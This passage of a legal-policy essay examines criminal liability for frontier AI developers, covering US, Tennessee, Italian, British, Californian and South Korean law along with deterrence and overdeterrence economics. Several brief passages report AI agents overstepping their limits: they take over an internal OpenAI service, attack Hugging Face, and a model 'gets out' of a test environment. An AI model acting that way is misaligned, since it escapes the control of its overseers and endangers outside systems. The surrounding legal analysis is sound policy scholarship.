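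The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 when the new Congress begins. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses that phrase once without defining it, so the narrower bill will need careful drafting.

### Fair notice and vague laws

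American courts can strike down a criminal statute as void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and juries to decide the standard case by case. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because employers paid several rates and the boundaries of a locality were unclear.

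The Sanders bill's first definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. It requires a comparison with human performance, and the result depends on which humans the tester chooses, since a system might beat the average adult at most tasks and lose to a specialist at every one. The result also depends on how the tester counts the tasks. A model that beats people at ten kinds of written work and at none of five kinds of negotiation wins at most of the fifteen tasks. If another tester divides negotiation into fifteen kinds, the same model wins at ten of twenty-five and is legal.

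The sponsors seem to have noticed a version of this problem. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, while the bill they introduced covers only systems that outperform humans in most domains. The bill's definition is narrower and slightly clearer, but a developer still couldn't tell whether a model met it without guessing how a jury would count the domains.

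The rule on warning traits is harder to defend. Reason reports that it covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule for sentencing people previously convicted of crimes that carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had applied it by imagining an ordinary example of each crime and estimating its danger. Jurors deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would have to imagine a technology that doesn't yet exist and how the trait might lead to it.

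The six listed traits give developers more guidance, though sometimes only a little more. One trait is the capacity to deceive humans, which a chatbot that bluffs well at poker arguably has. Another is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether doubling the pace counts as greatly accelerating it.

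Reason argues that the bill would already outlaw the leading companies' models, because its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". That follows if the sponsors are right about the models, but it is an objection to the bill's breadth. A law that plainly banned every current frontier model would give fair notice, and the argument would be about whether the ban was wise.

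A general crime of recklessly endangering people with AI would probably not be too vague. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court stressed that it did not object to laws that require a jury to decide whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk. English judges have taken a similar view. In *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004), two hospital doctors had failed to recognise an infection that killed a patient after knee surgery. They argued that gross negligence manslaughter was circular, since the jury convicts if it thinks the negligence bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions.

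Requiring knowledge can make some vague laws acceptable, because a person who knows they are breaking a rule can hardly claim that it surprised them. Requiring recklessness helps less, because an executive cannot consciously disregard the risk of breaking a rule without some idea of what it prohibits. It would help more if a regulator examined each plan and ruled on it in advance, which the bill's new department could do once it existed.

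### Crimes limited to one kind of harm

Tennessee's SB 1493 was meant to solve the problem of notice by listing the kinds of training it prohibited. As introduced, the bill made knowingly training AI to do anything on the list a Class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder in that state, with a minimum sentence of 15 years. The list included encouraging suicide or homicide, but also much more ordinary behavior, such as giving emotional support through open-ended conversation, acting as a companion, or simulating a human being in voice or appearance.

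A precise list of prohibited conduct can still cover ordinary work. Nearly every general-purpose chatbot will comfort a user who has had a bad day, and its developers train it to respond kindly. An engineer could have read the bill, understood it correctly and concluded that routine work on a voice assistant would carry a longer sentence than many people receive for homicide. The bill's knowledge requirement would not have protected the engineer, who would have known what they were training the model to do. The legislature eventually replaced the felony with a study.

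The GUARD Act, a federal bill from October 2025, took a more cautious approach to some of the same harms. It would criminalize designing or supplying a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it may draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide, with a fine of up to $100,000. Recklessness is easier to apply here than in the Sanders bill because the harm is familiar and specific, and a developer can test for it.

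In September 2026, while his criminal investigation of OpenAI was still under way, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes, Rohrer reported. Penalties aimed at the company would not expose individual engineers or executives to prosecution.

Britain has gone furthest in treating the building of a model as a crime in itself. Its law makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images. The offence applies even if nobody uses the tool or is harmed by it. Few people object to this form of abstract endangerment, because a program built for that purpose has no legitimate use.

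That is also why the offence is a poor model for frontier AI. A company that builds a general image generator has not made it for producing abuse images, even if it can produce them, but someone who retrains it for that purpose has committed the offence. Frontier models that can find flaws in computer systems are useful to the people who defend those systems, so a law limited to models built for attack would miss nearly all of them. Extending the law to every model capable of attack would make it cover the defenders' tools too.

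In Britain, a company checking whether its model can produce child abuse images may have to produce some, which is illegal. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed letting authorised companies and child-protection groups carry out such tests. Any law against possessing a dangerous frontier model needs a similar exception, because a developer whose evaluation reveals a banned trait already possesses the model and needs a lawful way to report the result and deal with it.

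### Italy's offence of omitting safety measures

Italy's approach is more general. Article 24 of its Law 132 of 2025 required the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The offences would apply to intentional or negligent failures that create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security.

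The draft article 437-bis of the criminal code, on omitted safety measures in high-risk AI, follows from that instruction. It would come after article 437, which punishes anyone who deliberately fails to install equipment meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work. Article 437 carries a sentence of six months to five years, or three to ten years if a disaster or injury follows. The enabling law did not set the penalty for the AI offence.

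An offence of this kind would in one respect be easier to prove against the executive with the memo than reckless endangerment. A prosecutor could succeed without proving that the executive had read the warning, provided the failure to fix the test environment was negligent. But the prosecutor would also have to prove a concrete danger, which reckless endangerment does not require. If the model never got out, the defence could argue that nobody was ever at risk.

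The enabling law also requires rules for attributing liability that take account of how much control the person actually had over the system. Such a rule could protect a safety lead who had no real power over the system despite the title. It might also help a vice-president who claimed that no one could control an autonomous model, unless judges considered who controlled the decision to switch it on.

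The words "high-risk" could leave frontier developers largely outside the Italian offence. Under the EU's AI Act, they refer mainly to certain uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and to safety components of regulated products. General-purpose models have separate rules. A company that builds a frontier model into a recruitment tool provides a high-risk system, but the model's developer usually does not. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. If the offence follows those boundaries, it would not cover a break-in like the one in July 2026, which happened during internal tests of a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

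### California's perjury clause

The best-known argument about jailing AI developers concerned perjury, a much lesser crime than reckless development. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Each year a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years in prison.

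Y Combinator, a start-up investor, warned in an open letter that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that this was false. Perjury requires a person to say something they know is false, so an executive who made an honest mistake about a model's safety would have committed no crime.

Wiener was right about honest mistakes, but California law can still punish carelessness. Section 125 of its Penal Code treats a flat statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as if the speaker knew it was false. An executive who signed without reading the safety file, and had no real belief either way, could therefore have been criminally liable, while one who sincerely believed the certificate would not. That seems a reasonable standard for someone in charge of a technology that might cause mass casualties.

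Amendments in August 2024 replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, and Wiener's office announced that the bill no longer contained criminal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty is civil, so an executive who knowingly misled the public about such a risk would not face prison under SB 53. Lying to federal officials about it would already be a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

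### A general standard or a bright line

The perjury clause is a bright-line offence, which forbids a particular act that is fairly easy to recognise. The alternative is a general offence of recklessly creating a grave danger with AI. It could cover dangers nobody foresaw when the law passed, and a company could not escape it by complying with the letter of an outdated rule. But prosecutors would have to argue in each case about how large the risk was and whether the benefits justified it. The L'Aquila and TEPCO cases suggest that such prosecutions can fail.

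The most familiar bright-line rule proposed for AI is a ban on training large models without a licence. A report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, an American firm, recommended in March 2024 making it illegal to train a model above a set amount of computing power without government permission. It also urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with prison as a possible penalty. The U.S. Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* would create a body within the Commerce Department to examine AI safety.

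A computing limit is clear because developers can work out the figure before they start training, and jurors don't have to decide what superintelligence means. A common approximation is six times the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) times the number of pieces of text it will learn from (tokens). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the limit in the Sanders bill. With 120 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it needs about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

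A limit based on computing power is clear, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model just below the limit is hardly safer than one just above it. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed limit would gradually let more dangerous models through, and a regulator would have to keep revising it. A licence can also protect a company from liability for bad decisions, such as running a model in an environment its own staff have warned about.

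Defying an order to stop is a better bright line in one respect. The order names a particular company and activity, so nobody can claim they didn't know what was forbidden. Britain already uses this method for workplaces. An inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice, which can take effect immediately. The company can appeal to a tribunal but must normally obey in the meantime. Ignoring the notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove recklessness.

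For AI, this would mean that specialists make the difficult judgement about risk before any harm, instead of a jury making it afterwards. It works only if the specialists find out in time. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until several days after it happened, so no official could have ordered the company to stop. A regulator might have acted on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff learned that agents had taken over an internal service, but only if someone had been required to report it. The power to stop serious incidents would therefore have to come with a duty to report them.

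Making it a crime to lie to the regulator supports both of the other rules, because licences and stop orders depend on what the company discloses. But this offence would not cover a developer who was reckless but honest, such as the executive who sent the memo to the regulator and went ahead anyway. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the person who made the statement knew it was false, which was the weakness in the case against Boeing's chief technical pilot.

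| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Conduct it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment | The danger, the defendant's awareness of it, and the lack of a good enough reason | Danger that the defendant did not recognise |
| Training without a licence | The size of the run and the missing licence | Careless work by a licensed company, and dangerous models below the limit |
| Defying a stop order | The order and the decision to continue | Anything the regulator learns about too late |
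| Lying to a regulator | A false statement and knowledge that it was false | Danger that the developer reports truthfully |

A legislature could adopt more than one of these. An AI statute could follow German drunk-driving law and set a modest sentence for breaking a bright-line rule and a much longer one for a more dangerous breach by a person aware of a substantial risk to life. The shorter sentence would apply to an executive who only trained a model without permission. The longer one would apply to an executive who also had the memo, and that prosecution would start with a clear breach, as Don Blankenship's did. A licensed executive who ignored the same memo would face neither sentence, unless the licence required the company to fix known weaknesses before each training run.

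## Deterrence: whether the threat of prison makes companies safer

A legislature could make the executive's approval a crime in any of these ways. But the law would prevent harm only if executives thought about it and acted differently because of it, for instance by repairing the test environment before they approved the run.

Economists describe deterrence as a comparison between the gain from breaking the law and the expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose a company saves $30 million by skipping a precaution, and this causes $100 million of harm. If courts make it pay for the harm only one time in four, the expected sanction is $25 million and the company comes out $5 million ahead. For the expected sanction to equal the harm, courts would have to demand $400 million each time they held the company liable.

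In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1985) argues that the state should fine offenders as much as they can pay before it turns to prison, since otherwise it could deter the same people at less cost with a larger fine and a shorter sentence. A fine only transfers money, while a prison term uses up guards' time, buildings and the prisoner's working years. So prison makes economic sense when the fine needed to deter someone is more than they own. This is more likely when offenders often escape punishment and when they gain a lot from the offence.

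### When damages cannot reach far enough

If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay at most $50 billion in damages, or 5% of the loss. It is judgment-proof for the other 95%, which the victims or the public bear.

Suppose that better containment would cost this developer $1 billion and cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Society can expect to save $5 billion, so the work is worth doing. But the developer can expect to save only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so it will not do the work if it cares only about money.

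The 5% figure leaves out several factors. Claimants might collect much less than $50 billion, because they might fail to prove their case and because a disaster could wipe out the future profits that a company's market value depends on. Insurance could add to what they collect. The leading developers are also worth far more than $50 billion, and damages from a company worth $500 billion could cover half the loss. Even if nobody sued, the company would lose customers after a disaster, which gives it another reason to be careful.

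### Punishing employees when the company already pays

Even a company that can pay for all the harm from an accident may not be able to make its employees careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show why with an example in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. An employee can reduce the chance of an accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm, which the company must pay for, so it wants the employee to be careful. But it cannot see whether they are, and the worst it can do after an accident is withhold their wages.

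| | Careful employee | Careless employee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 4% |
| Expected reward if the company can only withhold wages | $30,000 | $31,030 |
| Expected reward if the state also imposes a $100,000 fine | $30,000 | $28,000 |

The rewards are net of the cost of taking care. An employee who faces only the company's penalty does better by being careless. The state's fine reverses this, because the state can collect money that the company can't. The company has to raise wages to cover the risk of the fine, but it still benefits because fewer accidents cut its total cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000.

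Polinsky and Shavell would consider prison only for employees who fall below a set standard of care, and only where even a fine is too small to deter them. If courts made no mistakes, employees would meet the standard and the state could threaten prison without having to use it. But courts can make mistakes, so even careful employees would face some risk of prison.

The example assumes that the company pays for all the harm, which the $50 billion developer cannot do. If the company had to pay only 5% of the harm, or $25,000, care would save it an expected $750, less than the $2,000 the care costs, so it would prefer a careless employee. The $100,000 fine would still work, because care would then save the company and the employee $3,750 together. A $30,000 fine would not, because the joint saving would be only $1,650, and the company could raise the employee's pay to cover the fine. It could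 also pay an executive more for risking prison, but many people would refuse the offer.

Companies do much of the policing of their own staff, and liability can discourage them from doing it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, worry that a company that monitors its staff closely will uncover offences for which it then has to pay, so they favour lighter penalties for companies that monitor and report. Hamdani and Klement argue that a penalty harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage monitoring altogether. An AI developer that reads its agents' written reasoning will likewise find more incidents than one that does not, and prosecutors should count that in its favour.

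### What a small chance of prison amounts to

Suppose an executive believes that approving a risky training run carries a 2% chance of a five-year prison sentence. The expected sentence is 2% of 1,825 days, or 36.5 days. If the executive would make $20 million by keeping to the release schedule, that is nearly $550,000 for each expected day in prison, and a purely calculating person might approve the run.

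But the figure includes only time in prison. A conviction could also disgrace the executive and end their career, and even an executive who is acquitted might first face years of investigation and legal bills. Insurance can pay for lawyers, but the executive would still have to serve any prison sentence. On the other hand, a judge might suspend the sentence, and people tend to worry less about a punishment that is years away.

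Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, ask whether longer sentences or likelier ones deter more. The answer depends largely on what people dread about prison. A 2% chance of five years and a 10% chance of one year both come to 36.5 expected days. But suppose the disgrace of going to prison at all is as bad as four extra years inside. The five-year sentence then counts as nine years and the one-year sentence as five. Multiplied by their probabilities, these come to about 66 and 183 days, so the shorter but likelier sentence is almost three times as great a threat. This may well describe executives, who have a lot of reputation to lose.

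### Studies of corporate offenders

The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime also concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more consistently than the severity of the sentence, and that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence. Most of that research is about street crime, and executives differ from burglars in how they plan and what they stand to lose.

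*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on deterring crime by companies and their staff. It judged 265 studies eligible, but its averages are based on far fewer. The studies' data ranged from official records to surveys asking people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. The table gives average correlations from studies that made comparisons at a single point in time. A positive number means that stronger measures went with less offending.

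| Measure | Whose offending | Number of results | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.095 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
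| Several kinds of measure together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several kinds of measure together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.029 means that differences in punishment account for less than a tenth of one per cent of the differences in offending. Six further results on individuals, which compared the averages of two groups, gave a similarly small effect. However, the confidence interval runs from a slight increase in offending to a modest reduction, and the studies were too few and too varied to settle whether punishment works. "Punitive sanctions" also covers much more than prison, and "individuals" refers to whose behaviour the researchers measured, so none of the averages isolates the effect of jailing executives.

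Simpson and colleagues found that older studies and those with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, so better research might find even smaller effects.

The results for regulation are inconsistent. The correlation for companies is slightly negative, yet eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large reduction in offending. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) analysed 80 results from 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single type of measure with a significant deterrent effect. The paper draws a comparison with responsive regulation, in which officials start with persuasion and move to punishment if a company does not cooperate. If the comparison is right, prison may do more good as the last step in a system of inspections than on its own.

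### Price-fixing

Price-fixing ought to be a good test, because the United States has jailed executives for it for decades. The gains are large, with U4, an anti-corruption research centre, citing an estimate that American cartels overcharge buyers by 30% on average. Justice Department officials have long called prison the best deterrent, and have described international cartels that stayed out of the United States because their members feared jail there. Those accounts are valuable because they show the same people behaving differently under different laws. But officials hear them from the price-fixers they catch, and nobody knows how typical those price-fixers are.

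Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so if prosecutors found fewer cartels after sentences rose, executives might have stopped fixing prices or become better at concealing it. To address this, some economists have compared illegal cartels with older ones that were legal at the time. Very small and very large overcharges are rarer among the illegal cartels, which suggests that enforcement prevents some cartels from forming. But that enforcement includes fines on companies as well as prison.

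More direct evidence on prison is thin. *Should Price Fixers Finally Go to Prison?* reports that repeat offenders in the United States are less likely to receive a prison sentence, which is odd if prison is meant to deter reoffending. *An Empirical Inquiry into Cartel Overcharges and Cartel Fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) uses a stronger design, but it examines the European Commission's 2006 guidelines on fining companies rather than prison sentences. It also finds that market concentration, the number of buyers and the length of a cartel affect overcharges, so a simple comparison between countries that do and do not jail price-fixers could be misleading.

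Even good evidence that prison deters price-fixing would apply to only part of the AI problem. The US Department of Justice prosecutes cartels criminally only for agreements whose sole purpose is to eliminate competition, and the people involved usually know they are breaking the law. An executive who lies to a regulator about an evaluation or defies an order to stop is in much the same position, unlike one who approves a training run that might cure diseases but might also cause a disaster.

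### South Korea's law on serious accidents

South Korea has come closer than most countries to testing the threat of prison for unsafe management. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2021) punishes business owners and responsible managers, as well as companies, when breaches of their safety duties cause casualties. If a worker dies as a result, a manager can face at least a year in prison.

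The law took effect in January 2022, at first only for businesses with 50 or more employees and for larger construction projects. Park, Woo and Lee, writing in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, used national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 to test whether injury and death rates had improved more in covered businesses than in those not yet covered. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally.

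The study found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Rates of work-related disease did fall significantly in construction, but many such diseases take years to develop, so a law less than two years old is not an obvious explanation. The study covers only the first two years of enforcement, and large and small businesses may have been changing in different ways regardless of the law.

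Courts also sent few defendants to prison. The first 22 rulings were all guilty verdicts, but only three sent a chief executive to prison, according to Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. In August 2025 the research service of South Korea's parliament reported that 917 of 1,252 cases, or 73%, were still unresolved. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants and suspended 85.7% of sentences, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. On those figures, at most about one in eight defendants who got a verdict went to prison. The law might have had more effect if executives had expected to go to prison.

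Workplace deaths in South Korea have fallen since the law took effect, but they were falling long before it. In *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, Kang (2022) gives a rate of 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, an average fall of about 6% a year. In *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*, Kim (2026) reported 113 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, 24 fewer than a year earlier, even though deaths in manufacturing rose.

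Construction deaths have declined too, but Financial News' *One in Two Fatal Industrial Accident Victims Works in Construction* (2026) links this to heavier government inspections as well as to the law. There was also less building work, which would reduce deaths even if sites stayed just as dangerous. Construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, according to the Korean news outlet Bizhankook.

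Such a law might frighten executives and still fail, for at least two reasons. First, executives may not have enough control to prevent accidents. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show that making executives more responsible does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends partly on how much control they have over workers. An AI executive can cancel a training run but has much less control over what a model does once it is running, so the threat of prison should have more effect on the decision to cancel. Second, executives may protect themselves instead of their workers. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that staff were writing papers to shield their chief executives. Companies will produce thick safety files if prosecutors treat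 them as proof of care.

### Banks in Britain and workplaces in Australia

The PRA's 2020 evaluation of Britain's senior managers regime relied heavily on surveys and interviews, and most of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. Managers have reasons to tell their regulator what it wants to hear. Their answers are still useful because they can describe changes that don't appear in enforcement figures, such as a director starting to ask for test results.

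This evidence cannot separate the effect of the unused offence of causing a bank to fail from that of the rest of the regime, because they took effect at the same time. If bankers became more careful, they may have been worried about fines, bans or having their names on a list of responsibilities.

Workplace manslaughter laws provide little clear evidence on whether the threat of prison makes companies safer. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 punishes only organisations, so its record can't show the effect of punishing individuals. The Australian offences apply to company officers, but each state has few workplace deaths. If a state had 60 a year, chance alone would often move that number up or down by about eight, so a law that prevented six deaths a year could easily go unnoticed. To detect an effect, researchers would have to combine data from several states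 over many years and account for the new inspectors and higher company fines that often accompany such laws.

No study described here isolates the effect of individual criminal liability. Even the Korean comparison measures the effect of a law that punishes companies and executives together. On this evidence, inspections combined with credible penalties probably reduce some corporate offending, but the separate effect of threatening executives with prison is unknown.

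### How far this applies to AI

Only a few dozen people make the biggest decisions about frontier models, too few for a statistical study of whether prison deters them. But deterrence could work better in such a small group, because a regulator can watch a few companies much more closely than South Korea can watch every building site, and AI executives would quickly hear about the first conviction.

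The rewards of developing frontier AI weaken deterrence. An executive whose shares could be worth billions may accept a small chance of prison, especially if releasing a model second would lose them most of that money. Some executives also want to be remembered for curing diseases, and a fine does not offset that motive.

A developer that is more cautious than its rivals risks falling behind them. A criminal law that applies to every developer reduces this risk, because each can pause to fix a weakness knowing that its rivals would have to do the same. It also gives cautious managers a reason they can offer impatient investors. But the law helps only among companies that prosecutors can reach, so it would do little to reassure an American executive worried about a Chinese rival.

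Executives' confidence that no disaster will happen may be the biggest obstacle to deterrence. Suppose an executive would have a 50% chance of a 20-year sentence if a disaster happened, which is an expected ten years. If the true risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected sentence is 3.65 days. If the executive believes the risk is 1 in a million, the sentence they expect is about five minutes. Longer sentences hardly help, since doubling the term would raise this only to about ten minutes. Stockton Rush, who trusted his own life to the hull of the *Titan* submersible, probably would not have changed it for fear of a manslaughter charge.

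An evaluation can sometimes correct this overconfidence, so a law that requires one may do more good than a law that punishes people for what they should have known. Overconfidence also weakens deterrence less when the penalty is for breaking a clear rule, because an executive who thinks the model is perfectly safe still knows whether a regulator has ordered the company to stop.

### Disasters that leave no court

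A law that punishes only completed harm cannot deter anyone from risking a disaster that would leave no court to try them.

The threat of prison also distorts the incentives to prevent smaller disasters. Suppose that a training run has a 1% chance of killing a thousand people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths are 10 from the smaller disaster and 800,000 from the larger. But only the smaller one could lead to a trial, so an executive who cared only about avoiding prison would spend the whole safety budget on preventing it.

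Offences tied to earlier conduct avoid this problem, because prosecutors can act while the courts still function. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing harmless attempts increases deterrence because it raises the expected sanction for everyone who attempts a crime. With full information, a court could set the same penalty whether or not harm followed. Shavell is writing about attempted crimes, but the same reasoning applies to reckless risk-taking.

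The sentences would not need to be long. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a developer that trains a model in defiance of an order to stop, and the executive responsible would get six months. The expected sentence is about 36.5 days, the same as for a 2% chance of five years. But anyone who dreads the disgrace of prison more than its length would find the 20% chance of six months much more frightening. Unlike a manslaughter charge, this charge would not depend on a disaster that the executive thinks will never happen.

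Shavell adds that a court with imperfect information should try to estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed. A court would not need that estimate to convict someone of defying an order, but inspectors would still have to detect the breach. If a developer could hide a forbidden training run on its own computers, the chance of being caught might fall from 20% to 1%, and the expected punishment from the six-month sentence would then be less than two days in prison.

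## Overdeterrence: what the threat of prison could cost

A law that frightens executives who expect no disaster will also frighten people doing worthwhile work. When a law discourages worthwhile conduct, lawyers and economists call it overdeterrence. The risk is greatest when the penalty is severe and nobody can tell in advance what the law requires.

### How a vague rule makes people too careful

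Suppose a developer must decide how long to test a model before using it. Each week of testing costs $2 million. The law requires "reasonable care", but nobody knows how many weeks a jury will consider reasonable. The table is in millions of dollars, and its last two columns add the cost of testing to the expected sanction.

| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Cost to society | Chance a jury finds the testing inadequate | Cost to developer if the sanction equals the harm | Cost to developer if the sanction is five times the harm |
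|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 90% | 11.2 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 50% | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 10% | 12.2 | 13 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 0% | 16 | 16 |

Four weeks of testing is best for society, and a developer that only has to pay for the harm it causes will choose four. If the sanction is five times the harm, the developer will test for six weeks, spending an extra $4 million to prevent $1 million of harm. A clear rule requiring four weeks would avoid this, because a developer that obeyed it would face no sanction, however harsh the penalty for breaking it.

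Calfee and Craswell (1985) explain the effect in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. Extra care reduces both the harm a defendant may have to pay for and the chance of having to pay at all. Let x be the riskiness of the conduct, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court condemns the conduct. L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with x. At the level of risk that is best for society, a defendant who would have to pay for all the harm has a reason to be even more careful if F′L > (1 − F)L′.

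Uncertainty can also make people careless. If prosecutors caught one in four developers regardless of how long they had tested, and the penalty equalled the harm, the developer in the table would do best not to test at all. The remedy in deterrence theory is to multiply the penalty by four. Calfee and Craswell show that this multiple is too high when extra care also makes punishment less likely, and that the right multiple can even be less than one.

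The model assumes that defendants care only about average gains and losses, although most people fear prison more than that implies. Even so, two unnecessary weeks of testing would be a small loss if the table underestimates the harm. But the model also assumes that people respond to the law only by taking more care, when they can also give up the work, avoid finding out about risks, hide incidents or leave the country.

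### Research that nobody does

In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people. Congress responded by making it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. A 2002 law required laboratories that held any of the most dangerous germs and toxins to register, and required the government to vet their staff.

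Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not regulate. Morse (2015) gives their figures in *Pathogen Security*.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 |

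The cost of each *Klebsiella* paper also rose, to about 1.5 times what it had been. After adjusting for that, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The laws may not have caused all of this increase. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, as did the yearly number of papers, and some of the new money may have paid for expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Morse makes several objections of this kind. They are sound, though Morse is hardly neutral, having co-chaired the committee behind the original rules of the 1990s.

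The comparison also can't separate the effect of fearing prison from the burden of security measures and paperwork. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, but many worried that an accidental breach would damage their careers.

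A company that expects to earn billions from a model will tolerate far more legal risk than a microbiologist who depends on grants and can switch to another organism. University groups and small AI safety organisations are more like the microbiologist, since they have little to gain from a dangerous experiment and few lawyers to tell them whether it is legal.

The evidence about doctors is stronger. In December 2004 a woman died during a caesarean at Ono Hospital in Fukushima prefecture, Japan. Police arrested her obstetrician in February 2006. Prosecutors charged him with professional negligence causing death, the offence later used against TEPCO's executives, and with failing to report the death to the police. A court acquitted him in 2008.

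Morita (*Criminal prosecution and physician supply*, 2018) used the case as a natural experiment, because it suddenly made prosecution seem more likely in one prefecture. Morita compared changes in Fukushima with changes elsewhere, and also used synthetic control, which combines data from other places to estimate what would have happened in Fukushima without the prosecution. The number of obstetricians fell by 13%, and some moved into gynaecology, which is less risky. Doctors in other specialties did not react the same way. The acquittal did not undo the effect, which Morita takes as a sign that the prosecution and the disgrace it brought mattered more than the sentence.

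This is a good design, but it rests on one case in one prefecture, so some other local change could explain part of the fall. The comparison between prefectures could also understate the effect if the arrest frightened obstetricians throughout Japan. Civil claims seem to have much less influence on how obstetricians work. In *Influence and Deterrence*, doctors who had heard about a lawsuit against themselves or a colleague performed only slightly more caesareans, and the increase did not last.

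Losing 13% of obstetricians is plainly bad, because women go on having babies. Some people would welcome a 13% fall in frontier training runs, but even they have reason to worry about which people the law drives away. A company's safety lead could be liable under several of the rules prosecutors might use, and a careful person is likely to dread prison more than a careless one. If careful people turn down the job, the law will have made the company more dangerous.

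### Risks that nobody investigates

A company that tests its product and finds a danger has produced evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that victims can use the records to help prove that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same reason not to test, but regulators often push them to do it anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face no comparable pressure.

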